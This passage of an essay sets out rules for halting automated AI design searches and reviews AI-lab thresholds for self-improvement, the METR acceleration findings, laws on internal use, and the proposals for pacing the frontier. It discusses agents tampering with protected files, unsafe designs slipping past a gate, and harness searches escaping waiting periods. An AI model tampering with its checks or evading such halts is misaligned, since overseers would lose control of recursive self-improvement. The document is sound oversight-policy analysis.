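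An unconfirmed flag from a tampering auditor should only pause acceptance, since even good auditors flag some harmless edits. A change to a protected file is unambiguous, so a program can halt the search without anyone's approval.

The second rule needs a sealed set of tasks, separate from the hidden set that the gate uses. The margin has to be wide because the team will run the check repeatedly. Over 20 independent checks, a healthy search would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm with a margin of two standard errors, and under 3% with a margin of three.

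The search need not halt when a candidate fails a safety test, because the gate is meant to reject such candidates. An accepted design that later fails is a reason to halt, because the gate missed the problem and may have passed other unsafe designs in the same way.

The capability rule is practical because two teams have already compared an evolved agent with the original. The rule would not have stopped the search in AIDE², where the evolved proposer did no better than the original, but it would have stopped the one in Hyperagents, where the evolved meta agent did far better. The margin should be an absolute difference because a ratio is undefined when the original's gain is zero, as it was in Hyperagents.

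Stopping the search should be easier than restarting it. Any one reviewer, on-call engineer or automatic trigger should be able to halt it, but someone who is not responsible for its results should have to approve the restart. OpenAI's training guidelines have a similar asymmetry, since a single senior leader can veto a run.

### Company thresholds for AI self-improvement

The large developers have their own thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. AI reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate the research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to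 halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds. The first is met when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve.

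A METR study published on 5 November 2026 shows how hard such a threshold is to read. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

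The definition causes trouble too. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old one, which is below the threshold even though the total is close to it.

Within days, people reached different conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. In the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with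 some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the one to investors was based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress.

It is better to act on a forecast, because a change of pace takes months to show up in benchmarks. But the decision then depends on judgment, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against. METR (2026) says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is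 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Whoever has the power to halt the search should still see those details, even if it is fair to withhold them from the public.

Design searches can avoid some of this because a team can run the original proposer again alongside the current one, with the same starting design and budget. Nobody can repeat Anthropic's past year without AI to make that kind of comparison.

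### What the law requires for internal use

Most design searches happen inside a company before it sells anything, and laws have only begun to cover that stage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes largely the same approach.

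The European Union's AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply to those that a company places on the European market. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. That power is of little use against a search conducted entirely inside a laboratory, though the accompanying code of practice also asks its signatories to assess risks during development.

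None of these three laws requires anyone outside the company to approve a design search. They are also written in terms of models. An architecture search eventually produces a new model, but a harness search can make a system much more capable without changing the model.

Disclosure can also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps its own separate policy. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

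### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, both companies asked for something stronger. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. His sequel sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

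1. Developers must assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or an approved third party tests and audits models. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
4. After a large jump in capability, a developer must wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
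5. Safety and security standards rise with capability, and the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

The second and fifth principles would put the power to halt outside the company, which no arrangement described so far does. The fourth would limit how fast recursive self-improvement can proceed.

Anthropic has started a weaker version of the fourth on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety work can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while small-scale internal research continues.

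A harness search could avoid the waiting period, which starts when a company finishes training a model. A better harness around an older model would not trigger it. It is also unclear whether improving a harness counts as improving a future model. At AIDE²'s rate, a search could accept about 12 changes during a 14-day wait and between 50 and 80 during the longer one. A rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement should therefore also start the waiting period when a new harness produces a large enough improvement.

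OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also calls for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would concern monitorability. This is close to a safety case, since the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient before continuing.

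OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. According to Infocom, which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published, and the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. A more basic problem for harness search is that perplexity measures only the model, so it doesn't change when a search improves the code around a frozen model. In that case, detecting the improvement would depend entirely on the other evaluations.

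Neither company proposes to stop working toward automated research. OpenAI still aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei opposes letting a model build its successor with no human involvement, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The case against mandatory stops

The main objection to stopping is that a company that stops falls behind competitors that don't, including those in other countries. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump rejected Amodei's September call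 for a slowdown.

Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead, and it would recur with every frontier model. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model and the company could still sell the new one. But the lost time is still a strong objection to a rule that binds only one country.

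The usual reply is that a shared rule removes the disadvantage among the companies it covers, which is why both proposals ask for common standards. But those companies could still be at a disadvantage to companies the rule doesn't cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly accepts this, and rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, which Amodei doesn't answer in the essay.

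Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that laboratories with large legal teams would help write the rules and then shut others out. Large companies can indeed more easily afford audits, embedded evaluators and secure computing. However, the waiting period would delay the leading company most, and a newcomer well below the frontier would not have to wait at all. The danger of being shut out is greatest for a company about to reach the frontier, which would face all the costs at once without the revenue of those already there.

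Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The separation of powers partly addresses this, because an agency that can only halt systems may delay a good one for bad reasons but can't design or approve its own. Amodei's proposal also requires the authorities to follow a defined procedure. A deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would help too, because an agency that never has to explain a stop could threaten one to get other things it wants.

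Others think the proposed stops are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The proposed law would extend this to between 12 and 18 months, a more serious delay, but Congress would have to pass it first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

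Häggström's criticism is persuasive for frontier models, where 14 days is short compared with the months it can take to understand a new system. A stop is much easier to accept in a harness search. Pausing AIDE² for two days so that someone could read its latest change would have extended an eight-day run to ten days without losing the change.
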